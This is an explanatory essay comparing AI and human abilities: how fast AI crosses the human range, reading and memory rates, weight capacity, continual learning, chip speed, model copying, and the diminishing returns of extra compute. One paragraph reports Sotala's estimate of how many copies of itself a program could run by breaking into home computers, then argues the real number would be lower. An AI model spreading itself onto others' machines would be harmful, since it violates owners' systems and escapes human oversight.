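Much of the progress in chess came from faster computers, but better programming mattered at least as much. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, reports that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubled. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the leading program Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of recent gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

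Grace suggested that general AI might gain more from hardware than chess programs did, and made a rough estimate using human brain size. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling brain size is therefore an increase of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, which would predict a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, worth perhaps 300 Elo points at chess. Grace calls each step problematic. The estimate also assumes that a pattern among ordinary brains would hold for one twice as large, which nobody has observed.

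The next table shows how long it would take to cross the same 2,100 Elo points through hardware alone if computing power doubled every two years, roughly the historical pace for chips, or every six months. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew slightly faster than the faster of these rates, because companies bought more chips as well as better ones.

| Gain from each doubling | Half a doubling a year | Two doublings a year |
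|---|---|---|
| 45 points, as in chess programs | 93 years | 23 years |
| 300 points, Grace's rough figure for brains | 14 years | 3.5 years |

The crossing time varies from 93 years to three and a half years even when the people stay the same. A short crossing may therefore only mean that investors were spending heavily at the time. If spending on AI stopped growing, crossings could become slower again, even on tasks where people's abilities hardly differ.

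New tests can also exaggerate the speed-up. On ARC-AGI-3, AI went from near zero to roughly human level within six months. Designers of such tests choose tasks that current systems fail, and companies then start working on whatever those systems lack. Much of the ability a test requires may already exist by then, so scores can rise quickly once somebody adds the missing part. The time from a test's launch to human-level scores has also fallen, from about fifteen years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about seven for ImageNet. But that period includes the years when programs were worse than everybody, so it doesn't measure how long they took to pass through the human range.

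### What became of the narrow picture

Language models have now scored within the human range for years. In 2025, Yudkowsky replied on X to someone who called the village-idiot diagram completely wrong. He agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but argued that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also thought that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024, which would mean the crossing had barely begun when he wrote.

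Yudkowsky added that he had won the one clear bet on the question. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI could win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, because he also thought a gold was unlikely.

Five years is short compared with the history of AI, and very short compared with the half-century that chess took, but it is much longer than Bostrom's "few moments". It is enough time for a government to pass laws and a company to retrain its staff. In that time, over a billion people have started using AI that was better than them at some things and worse at others.

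People who still find the narrow picture plausible offer two main explanations for the delay. One is that language models learn by imitating human writing. The internet contains far more mediocre text than brilliant reasoning, so models quickly reached an ordinary human level and then had to improve by slower methods. The other is that models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. They move through the human range slowly because a large increase in knowledge improves performance only slightly, and a machine that learned as efficiently as a person might move through it faster.

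Both explanations fit what has happened, and the first also explains why scores might bunch near human level. But they limit the picture to a kind of AI that nobody has built, and the record of progress doesn't support that limit very clearly either. The first explanation would predict a slowdown after developers began to rely less on imitation, but METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time, kept rising steadily.

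Board games haven't been a good guide to language models either. Anyone who expected AI to take another forty years to advance from a competent student's level in mathematics to a researcher's was more wrong than Yudkowsky.

### From single skills to general ability

Chess may be a poor model for the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, because the gap between a beginner and a champion includes decades of practice. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the range might be much narrower if everyone had the same training, and suspected that people may even choose games like chess for competition because practice makes such a difference. Yudkowsky's diagram compares brains, but the measured crossings also reflect differences in training, so a slow crossing in chess doesn't directly contradict it.

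Alexander considered whether machines only seem to stay at human level for a while because they combine superhuman and subhuman abilities. In 2017, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any human driver but couldn't cope with ice or animals on the road. He still found it surprising that the average of these abilities so often fell inside the human range. One of his readers offered a good explanation. People hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so there are no tournaments for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Tasks where machines passed through the human range too quickly for anyone to arrange a match, such as arithmetic, rarely appear in lists of crossing times, so those lists probably make slow crossings look more typical than they are.

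A system with many skills will usually take longer to cross the human range than any one of its skills does. Suppose a job needs ten skills, machines take five years to cross the human range in each, and they enter the range in a new skill every year. If they enter the first in year 0, they finish the last in year 14, so the whole job takes nearly three times as long as a single skill. Grace made the same point without numbers, and saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow programs.

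Language models give some reason to expect a faster passage through the human range, because they improve at many skills at once. If a job requires ten skills and machines take five years to pass through the human range in each, they could pass through it for the whole job in five years by entering it in all ten skills in the same year. It would take longer if they entered it in one skill after another. Today's AI is between these two cases. Its programming and mathematics went through the human range within a few years of each other, while its ability to manage a long project has improved more slowly.

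Past crossings would be least useful as a guide if AI did most of the work of improving AI. AI Impacts noted that progress might then be much faster, although the human range would be just as wide. The gain of 43 points a year in chess came from human programmers and from chips that human engineers designed.

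## How machines and people compare in reading and remembering

The view that general learning machines will be superhuman from the start depends partly on the claims that computers take in far more information than people do and that they remember it exactly. Researchers have measured how fast people take in information and how much of it they keep, and have made some comparable measurements on language models. The results support the first claim better than the second.

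### How fast people take things in

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because readers can often guess it from the text before it. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits a second. The same typist is much slower with random characters, which can't be guessed.

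People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 12 bits a second. Memory champions take in shuffled cards at 18 bits a second and random binary digits at 5.

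*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count only the differences that matter to a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The rate also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives speech a rate of about 39 bits a second when counting sounds and about 13 when counting words. Object recognition reaches 30 to 50 bits a second in Zheng and Meister's own survey. So the figure of 10 is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of millions to match an ordinary internet connection.

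The senses gather information about 100 million times faster than people act on it, a ratio that Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 gigabits a second. The retina compresses this, and the optic nerve carries at most about 100 megabits a second.

This makes it easy to exaggerate the machine's advantage. One human eye receives data as fast as a computer with a gigabit connection. The computer seems to take in 100 million times as much as a typist only if we count everything that reaches the computer but just the part the typist uses. The machine's real advantage is with symbols, such as text, which a program can process far faster than a person can.

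People probably can't close this gap with better equipment. Elon Musk founded Neuralink to connect brains directly to computers because he considers fingers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second and that a telephone would do just as well.

### Twenty thousand lifetimes of reading

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most people read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, and Education Progress gives a ceiling of about 800 under laboratory conditions. If each character carries one bit of information, the average reader takes in about 20 bits a second.

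Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute for four hours every day. That is 57,600 words a day, 21 million a year and about 1.3 billion in sixty years. Few people read close to that much.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is roughly 25 trillion words, or 20,000 of these reading lifetimes. Even someone who read at the laboratory ceiling of 800 words a minute would need about 6,000 lifetimes. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 9,000 lifetimes at the ordinary reading speed.

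The conversion from tokens to words is approximate, because training sets include code and many languages, and token length varies between models. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model that can treat several words as one token. Its training set has 12.5 trillion tokens, but other recent models would divide the same text into more than 15 trillion. Differences of this size hardly matter when the gap between machines and people is a factor of thousands.

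Machines also read fast once they are in use. DeepSeek's model has a context window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which would take an average reader 52 hours. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. So the claim about high-bandwidth input is correct for text, but a fast reader may still forget most of a book or misunderstand it.

### How much people remember

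In the 1980s Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated how much people remember from their performance on tests, without guessing what a brain cell can store. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes or days later, the experimenters gave them tests that can detect even a vague memory, such as multiple-choice questions. Landauer often subtracted the scores of people who had never seen the material, to allow for good guesses, and divided the remainder by study time.

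The answer was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would store about 3 billion bits in seventy years, or 370 megabytes. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer made clear in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), that the number is not a limit on what a brain could hold.

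Zheng and Meister calculate a more generous limit. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping or forgetting would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. The brain seems to have room for far more. If each of its roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections could independently hold 5 bits, the total would be about 50 terabytes, ten thousand times what a lifetime appears to supply.

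One objection is that people absorb a great deal without noticing it. Zheng and Meister answer with experiments in which raising kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes reorganized part of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the full 180 in normal surroundings. Learning that difference perfectly takes only about two bits, because log<sub>2</sub>(180/40) is 2.2. This is a good reply about the general statistics of a scene, but it is less convincing about skills such as catching a ball, which people learn by practice and can't put into words. The true total could therefore be well above 4 gigabytes.

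### Files, context windows and weights

A computer returns a stored file exactly as it was saved, whether the file contains one contract or a million. A human translator with a laptop has this lossless recall too. The machine's advantage is that it can reread the files in seconds, while the translator has to read through them at 240 words a minute.

The context window is harder to classify because the text in it remains intact, but the model works from an internal record that may be incomplete. In the standard design, the model keeps a separate entry for every token and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to about 500 billion for a million tokens.

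Developers save memory and computation by compressing the record. In DeepSeek's model, some layers merge neighbouring entries and consult only a selection of the results. Other layers merge more entries together and consult all the results. For a million tokens, the model needs a tenth of the memory of the company's previous model and about a quarter of the computation per token. Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, compresses the record further. Three out of four of its attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones, have a fixed-size memory and overwrite old information as they read, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Such a model has every word of the contract in its window but may no longer have an exact record of clause 3 when it gets to clause 38.

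In a simple test of recall, a model must find one sentence hidden in a very long text. In harder tests, it must find several facts or connect them. *DeepSeek-V4* reports strong results with a million tokens, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks. But a small error rate adds up when a job depends on many details. A model with a 99% chance of correctly using each of forty independent definitions in a contract will get all forty right only 67% of the time.

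A model can also fail to use a record it has, as several did in Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching test. The best recent models use their records much better. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended both on software that preserved its earlier reasoning and on its ability to use that reasoning.

A model's weights are the least exact of its memories. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much weights can hold by training small models on random strings (*How much do language models memorize?*). Such strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers measured how much the model's help shortened a description of the strings, and gave the models more and more strings until this saving stopped growing. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that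 make up the weights). Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

Other experiments give lower figures. Li (2026) reports in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that an earlier estimate, based on made-up facts, was about 2 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 with a different set-up. The constant evidently depends on what the model has to store and how it is trained.

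DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits each. Its training text would take up about 16,500 gigabytes even after ideal compression, assuming four characters per token and one bit per character. The weights therefore have room for at most 2–4% of the text, and they also have to store grammar, reasoning and the model's other abilities. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates results from models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters to a model a thousand times larger.

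| What is measured | Approximate size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| What a person retains in a lifetime, at two bits a second | 0.4 |
| What a person could take in during a sleepless century | Under 4 |
| Capacity of the DeepSeek model's weights | 400–720 |
| That model's training text, ideally compressed | 16,500 |
| Upper limit from counting connections in a brain | 50,000 |

By these estimates, the model's weights can hold about a thousand times as much as a person has been shown to remember, but the model retains a smaller share of what it reads. People take in about 20 bits a second when reading and retain about 2 of them, or a tenth, for at least a few days.

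Some forgetting is useful. When Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues switched from random strings to real text, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and began to learn general patterns. A model with room for every sentence might be less likely to learn what sentences have in common.

### Facts that the weights lose

Most of the facts a model loses are rare. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the year a museum opened or the field a little-known computer scientist works in. Nobody can work out the answers by reasoning, so a model has to store them. Identifying a museum's opening year within the range 1500 to 2025, for example, takes about nine bits.

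Among 93 models of known size, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, though on reasoning tests a small model from 2026 can match one ten times larger from 2023. Better design therefore doesn't seem to let a model store more rare facts in the same number of parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

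A model that has not retained a fact may generate a false one. For years Li has asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had retained that the contest existed but generated false names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from one year.

According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra guesses on 51% of the questions it can't answer correctly. This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at the other ten has a rate of 100%, while one that declines all 100 has a rate of zero. Developers can lower the rate by training a model to decline more often, but Li warns that this training can also hide tens of percentage points of knowledge the model has.

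Wrong guesses are worse than gaps for someone relying on the answers. A translator who can't remember a Brazilian legal term looks it up, but a model that confidently supplies a wrong one gives its client no reason to check. "Lossless recall" describes files and the text in a context window, but not what a model learned in training. Li cites evidence that models can compensate by looking up obscure facts that the weights have lost, though a model still has to detect when it needs to.

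### Learning from less

The main objection to counting machines' vast reading as a strength is that it shows how slowly they learn, since people learn much more from far fewer words. A child who hears three hours of speech a day at 160 words a minute will have heard about 210 million words after twenty years, and by then most people can hold a conversation on almost anything in daily life. DeepSeek's model trained on more than 100,000 times as many words.

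The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine. The twenty-year-old usually speaks one or two languages and has studied a few subjects, while the model has learned dozens of languages, along with law, medicine and programming. The twenty-year-old also started life with a brain that evolution had prepared for learning. However, Zheng and Meister's limit of 0.8 gigabytes for the whole genome suggests that this inheritance is small.

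Children also learn from more than words. An optic nerve that carried 100 megabits a second for sixteen hours a day would deliver about 1,000 terabytes by a child's fourth birthday, roughly eight times the size of DeepSeek's training text before compression. But visual data can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk, and nearly everything that reaches the eye is repetitive.

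Models also seem to need far more repetition than people do. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a public database. People often remember a surprising fact after hearing it once, though they would never finish reading the whole database.

Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling about threefold a year, and by one estimate sixfold. This doesn't show that models need fewer examples. Some developers do try to get more from each token. Kimi K2's developers chose a training method called Muon partly for this reason. DeepSeek later adopted Muon too, but still used twice as many tokens as Kimi K2 had a year earlier.

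People who expect superhuman machines reply that efficiency doesn't matter if there is enough data. This argument is strong for subjects that people have written about extensively, but weaker for a rare language, a new field of science or the habits of a particular company, where few examples exist.

Enough training text may also become harder to supply. Genewein and colleagues observe that models are growing faster than the world's stock of new, useful text. Developers can have models write their own training material, but performance levels off or even gets worse if they train the next model on that output unchanged. Improving the output first gives better results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by searching for better moves than its network first suggested and then training the network on them. The method works better in games and mathematics, where a program can check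 its results, than in negotiation or management.

### Learning on the job

A new employee keeps learning after training ends, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep gaining competence from experience, among the large open problems in AI. They also describe a fairly broad consensus that today's standard methods won't reach human-level AGI without such additions.

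A model could keep learning if training continued to adjust its weights, but new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One way to reduce the risk is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, known as a LoRA adapter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter on a small language model. At that density, an adapter with 50 million parameters could hold up to about 100 million bits, as much as a person would retain in about two and a half years at two bits a second.

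So there seems to be plenty of room for new memories. But the adapters in that experiment took as many as 16,000 training steps to memorize random sequences, whereas an employee can change how they write after one complaint from a client. The hard part is working out what an experience means for future work without damaging other skills.

Another approach is to leave all the weights unchanged and give the model notes. If a translation company wrote 2,000 words of corrections and instructions every working day, a million-token window would hold about a year and a half of them. A search system could store any amount and fetch the relevant ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that some people already count this as continual learning, because it lets a system build on earlier work.

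Notes work well when a task contains an obvious cue. If the client prefers a certain English word for *contrato*, the system can look up that note whenever the Portuguese word appears. Notes work less well for a lesson such as "the client finds our tone too stiff", which should affect every sentence but matches no particular word. The model can keep that lesson in its context window permanently, but an experienced translator will have learned hundreds of such lessons, many of them never written down.

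Stored text can replace much of what an employee learns on the job, especially names, rules and past decisions, but it is a weaker substitute for skill that comes from practice. In early 2026 Todd found that models struggled to learn from experience over more than about a week. Longer context windows and better search have been narrowing the gap since then, but DeepSeek still described learning during use as a future direction that its million-token window might help researchers explore.

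### Whether a narrow channel helps

Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication pushes people to form abstractions. He starts from what *Living Together* (2017) calls an intelligence's embodiment factor, which is how much it can compute divided by how much it can communicate.

| | Desktop computer in 2017 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per second | About 10<sup>10</sup> operations | Perhaps 10<sup>18</sup> operations |
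| Communication per second | About 10<sup>9</sup> bits | About 100 bits |
| Embodiment factor | About 10 | About 10<sup>16</sup> |

The human figure is very uncertain, because it uses the computing power needed to simulate a brain as a proxy for what a brain computes. Using Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second would make it ten times higher still. No reasonable correction would bring it close to the computer's figure.

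People can share only a tiny fraction of what they think, so they can't all consult one common model of the world. Each person has to build their own, including a model of what other people know and want, and use it to decide which few words are worth saying. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described. Someone who knows that their partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find the partner sitting silently on the sofa, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears because she realizes that the other person has understood, without a word, that her mother has died. Boiling a kettle conveys almost no information, but it is enough here because each of them has a detailed model of the other.

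A machine that can send a billion bits a second could just transmit everything it knows. High bandwidth would then be a mixed benefit, because it would remove the pressure that made human thinking deep.

A language model has plenty of bandwidth, but its weights have far too little room for everything it reads, so it has to compress. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models began learning general patterns at the point where they could no longer memorize all their training data. Limited memory may therefore push a machine towards abstraction much as the limited bandwidth of speech pushes people, although the machine's abstractions may not be the same or as good.

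Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether the human abstractions that models pick up from text are enough. A system that learns mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw observation, a problem they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation, electromagnetism and calculus.

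That is probably true, but no person of that time could have done it either. It took generations of people running experiments and building on one another's results. The thought experiment is better evidence that reading can't replace observation than that machines are worse than people at forming concepts. Researchers could try a more modest version by training a model only on text from before 1900, giving it the results of later experiments, and checking whether it came up with any of the ideas physicists used to explain them.

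## What speed, scale and copying add

People who expect general machines to be superhuman from the start often point to how fast the hardware is and how easy it is to add more of it and copy programs onto it. A computer chip cycles millions of times as fast as a neuron can fire, but language models don't write millions of times as fast as people. How much these advantages help depends heavily on the task.

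### Fast chips and slower thought

In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the peak for neurons at about 1,000 signals a second and the speed of chips at about a billion cycles a second. The table combines these figures with the usual estimate of the brain's power use.

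| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals or cycles per second | 200 to 1,000 | 1 to 2 billion | 1 to 10 million |
| Signal speed, in metres per second | 100 to 120 | 150 million in a wire, 200 million in optical fibre | 1 to 2 million |
| Power, in watts | About 20 | About 1 billion for the largest new data centres | 50 million |

The power ratio counts against the machine as well as for it, since somebody has to supply the electricity.

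Bostrom pointed out that neurons are too slow to take many steps in quick succession. Anything the brain does in under a second uses little more than a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. Many important procedures in computing are hard to split into parts that can run at the same time, and a machine with fast sequential steps can run them far more efficiently than a brain can.

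Cannell agrees about the ratios but doubts that a high clock speed means fast thought. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, close to the physical minimum for the work it does. Each signal uses a roughly fixed amount of energy, so an equally efficient artificial brain running a thousand times as fast would need 10 kilowatts. One running a million times as fast would need 10 megawatts and, at the size of a human brain, would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

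This is a good argument against building such a machine the size of a brain, but a data centre has much more room. Running a million times faster on a million times the power also uses the same energy per thought. Spreading the machine out to cool it would lengthen the wires, but it would keep some of its speed advantage. A signal at half the speed of light crosses ten metres in about 67 billionths of a second, while a nerve signal takes a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres. The room-sized machine could therefore pass signals from end to end about 15,000 times as often as a brain.

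Cannell's point about memory is harder to answer. The brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, where it is used. A graphics chip keeps a network's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them. By Cannell's estimate, moving a brain-sized set of weights across the three centimetres between memory and processor takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A graphics chip from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Just holding the network would take about a thousand chips, which could then run about a thousand copies of it. The extra hardware would therefore run more minds, each at about the brain's speed.

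Language models show the same effect. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and its chip can read 5 trillion bytes a second from memory. The chip has to read every weight to generate a token, so it can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one customer. If the chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and each weight needs two, it has enough computing power for 5,000 tokens a second. It can reach that total by serving 100 customers at once and applying each weight it reads to all of them, but each customer still gets at most 50 tokens a second.

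Commercial services often give each user around 100 tokens a second. That is about 4,500 words a minute, nearly 40 times what an advanced typist manages. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through 20 million cycles for each of those tokens, so a hardware speed advantage of a million or more becomes an advantage of only tens of times in writing speed. But an hour of continuous writing costs only $9 at $25 per million tokens, a price within the range that companies have charged for their best models.

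Companies can speed up a single stream of text by dividing the model among many chips or by using chips with memory next to the arithmetic units. In October 2024 the chipmaker Cerebras announced 2,100 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion parameters, nearly 800 times the typist's speed. Memory traffic therefore does limit speed, but engineers can raise the limit by spending more on hardware. Cannell's argument shows that we can't infer from clock speed that a machine mind would be a million times as fast as ours, but it easily allows for one a hundred times as fast.

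He also concluded that if brains are so efficient, AGI would become feasible only when hardware had nearly stopped improving, which would leave little room for a sudden leap. That follows only if AGI needs a network about as large as the brain. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model has roughly a sixtieth as many parameters as the brain has connections, and such models already outperform most people at a wide range of tasks.

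### Copies that learn together

Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation, in which physical quantities directly represent numbers, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Digital computers may use more energy than necessary, but they allow exact copying because a digital program gives the same result on any suitable machine, while an analog device depends on the quirks of its own parts.

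Copying a trained program is a very quick way to get a skilled worker. A person usually takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising an American child to 18 cost $216,000 to $252,000. Copying the program costs only the hardware to run it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that owners would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost, which would drive wages for that kind of work down to the cost of the hardware.

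In 2012 Sotala also estimated how many copies of itself a program could run by breaking into home computers. The estimate was 12,000, assuming that the program was as good at this as the best malware authors, that home computers were a hundred times as powerful as in 2012, and that a mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. But on these figures, each copy would be spread over about thirty homes. A neural network that had to fetch weights over household internet connections would run very slowly, so the real number would probably be far lower.

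Making copies doesn't by itself teach any of them anything. Developers combine what copies learn during training, as follows.

1. They load identical weights onto many machines and give each machine different text.
2. Each machine calculates how a small change to every weight would improve its predictions on its own text.
3. The machines exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every machine makes the averaged change. The copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

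Suppose one weight is 0.50 and four copies compute changes of +0.04, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all four. Each copy has learned a little from text that only the others read.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, compared copies of a model to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. He was speaking to the BBC in May 2023, when he left Google. People can't share knowledge this way because they have to put what they know into words. A model with 1.6 trillion weights of 16 bits each contains about 26 trillion bits. A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second could transmit a change to every weight in about four minutes. At 10 bits a second, the rate at which people act on information, the same transfer would take 81,000 years.

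Hinton's picture is accurate about training, though averaging dilutes rare lessons. If only one of the four copies had processed text containing a certain Portuguese legal term, and it computed a change of +0.04 to a weight while the others computed none, the weight would move by only 0.01. In each round, the group learns roughly what a single copy would learn by reading all the text before making one change. The group does this faster, but the gain in speed tapers off because adding more copies hardly changes an average that is already accurate.

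The copies also have to stay nearly identical. Two networks that started from different random weights might both learn to recognize legal terms and dates, but use different parts for each. Averaging their weights would mix the two jobs and probably ruin both. Human brains would have this problem even if surgeons could read and change every connection.

Copies of the AI systems now in use mostly don't pool what they learn. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so a million copies can talk to a million customers all day without the model itself learning from the conversations. A company may later train a new version on some of the records if its customers agree, though a law firm that wants to keep its contracts secret probably won't. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronize their memories every hour. Today's copies come closest to this when they share a collection of notes.

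Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train one copy as a specialist on many lifetimes' worth of recorded or simulated experience, then run as many copies of it as customers want and halt them afterwards without losing anything. This takes only one round of training, so developers don't have to merge copies that have diverged.

### What more computing buys

With more computing power, a model can reason for longer, try a problem many times, or run as several copies working as a team. Each method improves results on some tasks, usually with diminishing returns.

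In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its new o1 model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in the computing spent on each answer. A preview of its next reasoning model, o3, followed a similar pattern, scoring 76% on ARC's first set of grid puzzles and 88% with 172 times as much computing.

Parallel attempts have the same drawback. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using another program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one succeeded for 56% of them. Automatic tests could check each fix, so users could find a successful one.

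Without such a check, users might choose the majority answer, which works only if the model is right more often than not. The next table shows how often the majority is right on a yes-or-no question if the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voting makes a slightly reliable model very reliable and a slightly unreliable one almost always wrong. Copies of one model also tend to share misconceptions, so the accuracy of real votes rises more slowly than the first row shows and eventually levels off.

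Teams of agents do best when a job splits into separate parts. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead model with several helpers beat a single model by 90% on its internal test of research tasks, such as finding the board members of every company in an index. The team used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Later that year, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with several kinds of team. A team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, but every kind of team did 39–70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Agents can lose more by having to communicate than they gain by sharing the work.

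Progress could be fast even with diminishing returns, because computing power grows so quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". For as long as those trends last, AI's ability would rise by one step a year if each tenfold increase adds a step, or tenfold a year if ability grows in proportion to compute. They consider any rate between these possible.

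Costs would also fall. At a conservative rate of a fourfold drop each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A household could then afford a level of quality that only a government could buy at first.

Percentage scores can also make useful gains look small. Ana, the translator who gets 98% of clauses right, produces a faultless forty-clause contract 45% of the time. Raising her accuracy by less than two points, to 99.9%, would make 96% of the contracts faultless. A client might be happy to use a hundred times as much computing to get that improvement.

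### Steps that stay slow

However fast a machine thinks, most projects include steps that take as long as they ever did, such as growing cells, pouring concrete or waiting for a client to reply. Sotala gives the formula for this, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for computers with many processors. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $n$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

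$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

Suppose a drug company's project takes ten months, eight of thinking and two of laboratory work. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the eight months shrink to about two and a half days. The laboratory work still takes two months, so the whole project is only about 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
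|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Only projects that consist almost entirely of thinking get most of the benefit. Software is a good example. Genewein and colleagues mention that Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, was ported from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. The programmers could check the new version by running tests on a computer, so they hardly had to wait for the outside world.

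The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl's pessimism. He observed that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. During the drug company's two months of laboratory work, its machines could do what used to be 200 months of thinking. They might choose better compounds for the next round, or plan a hundred other projects. The company would still wait two months for each result, but the results might be worth far more.

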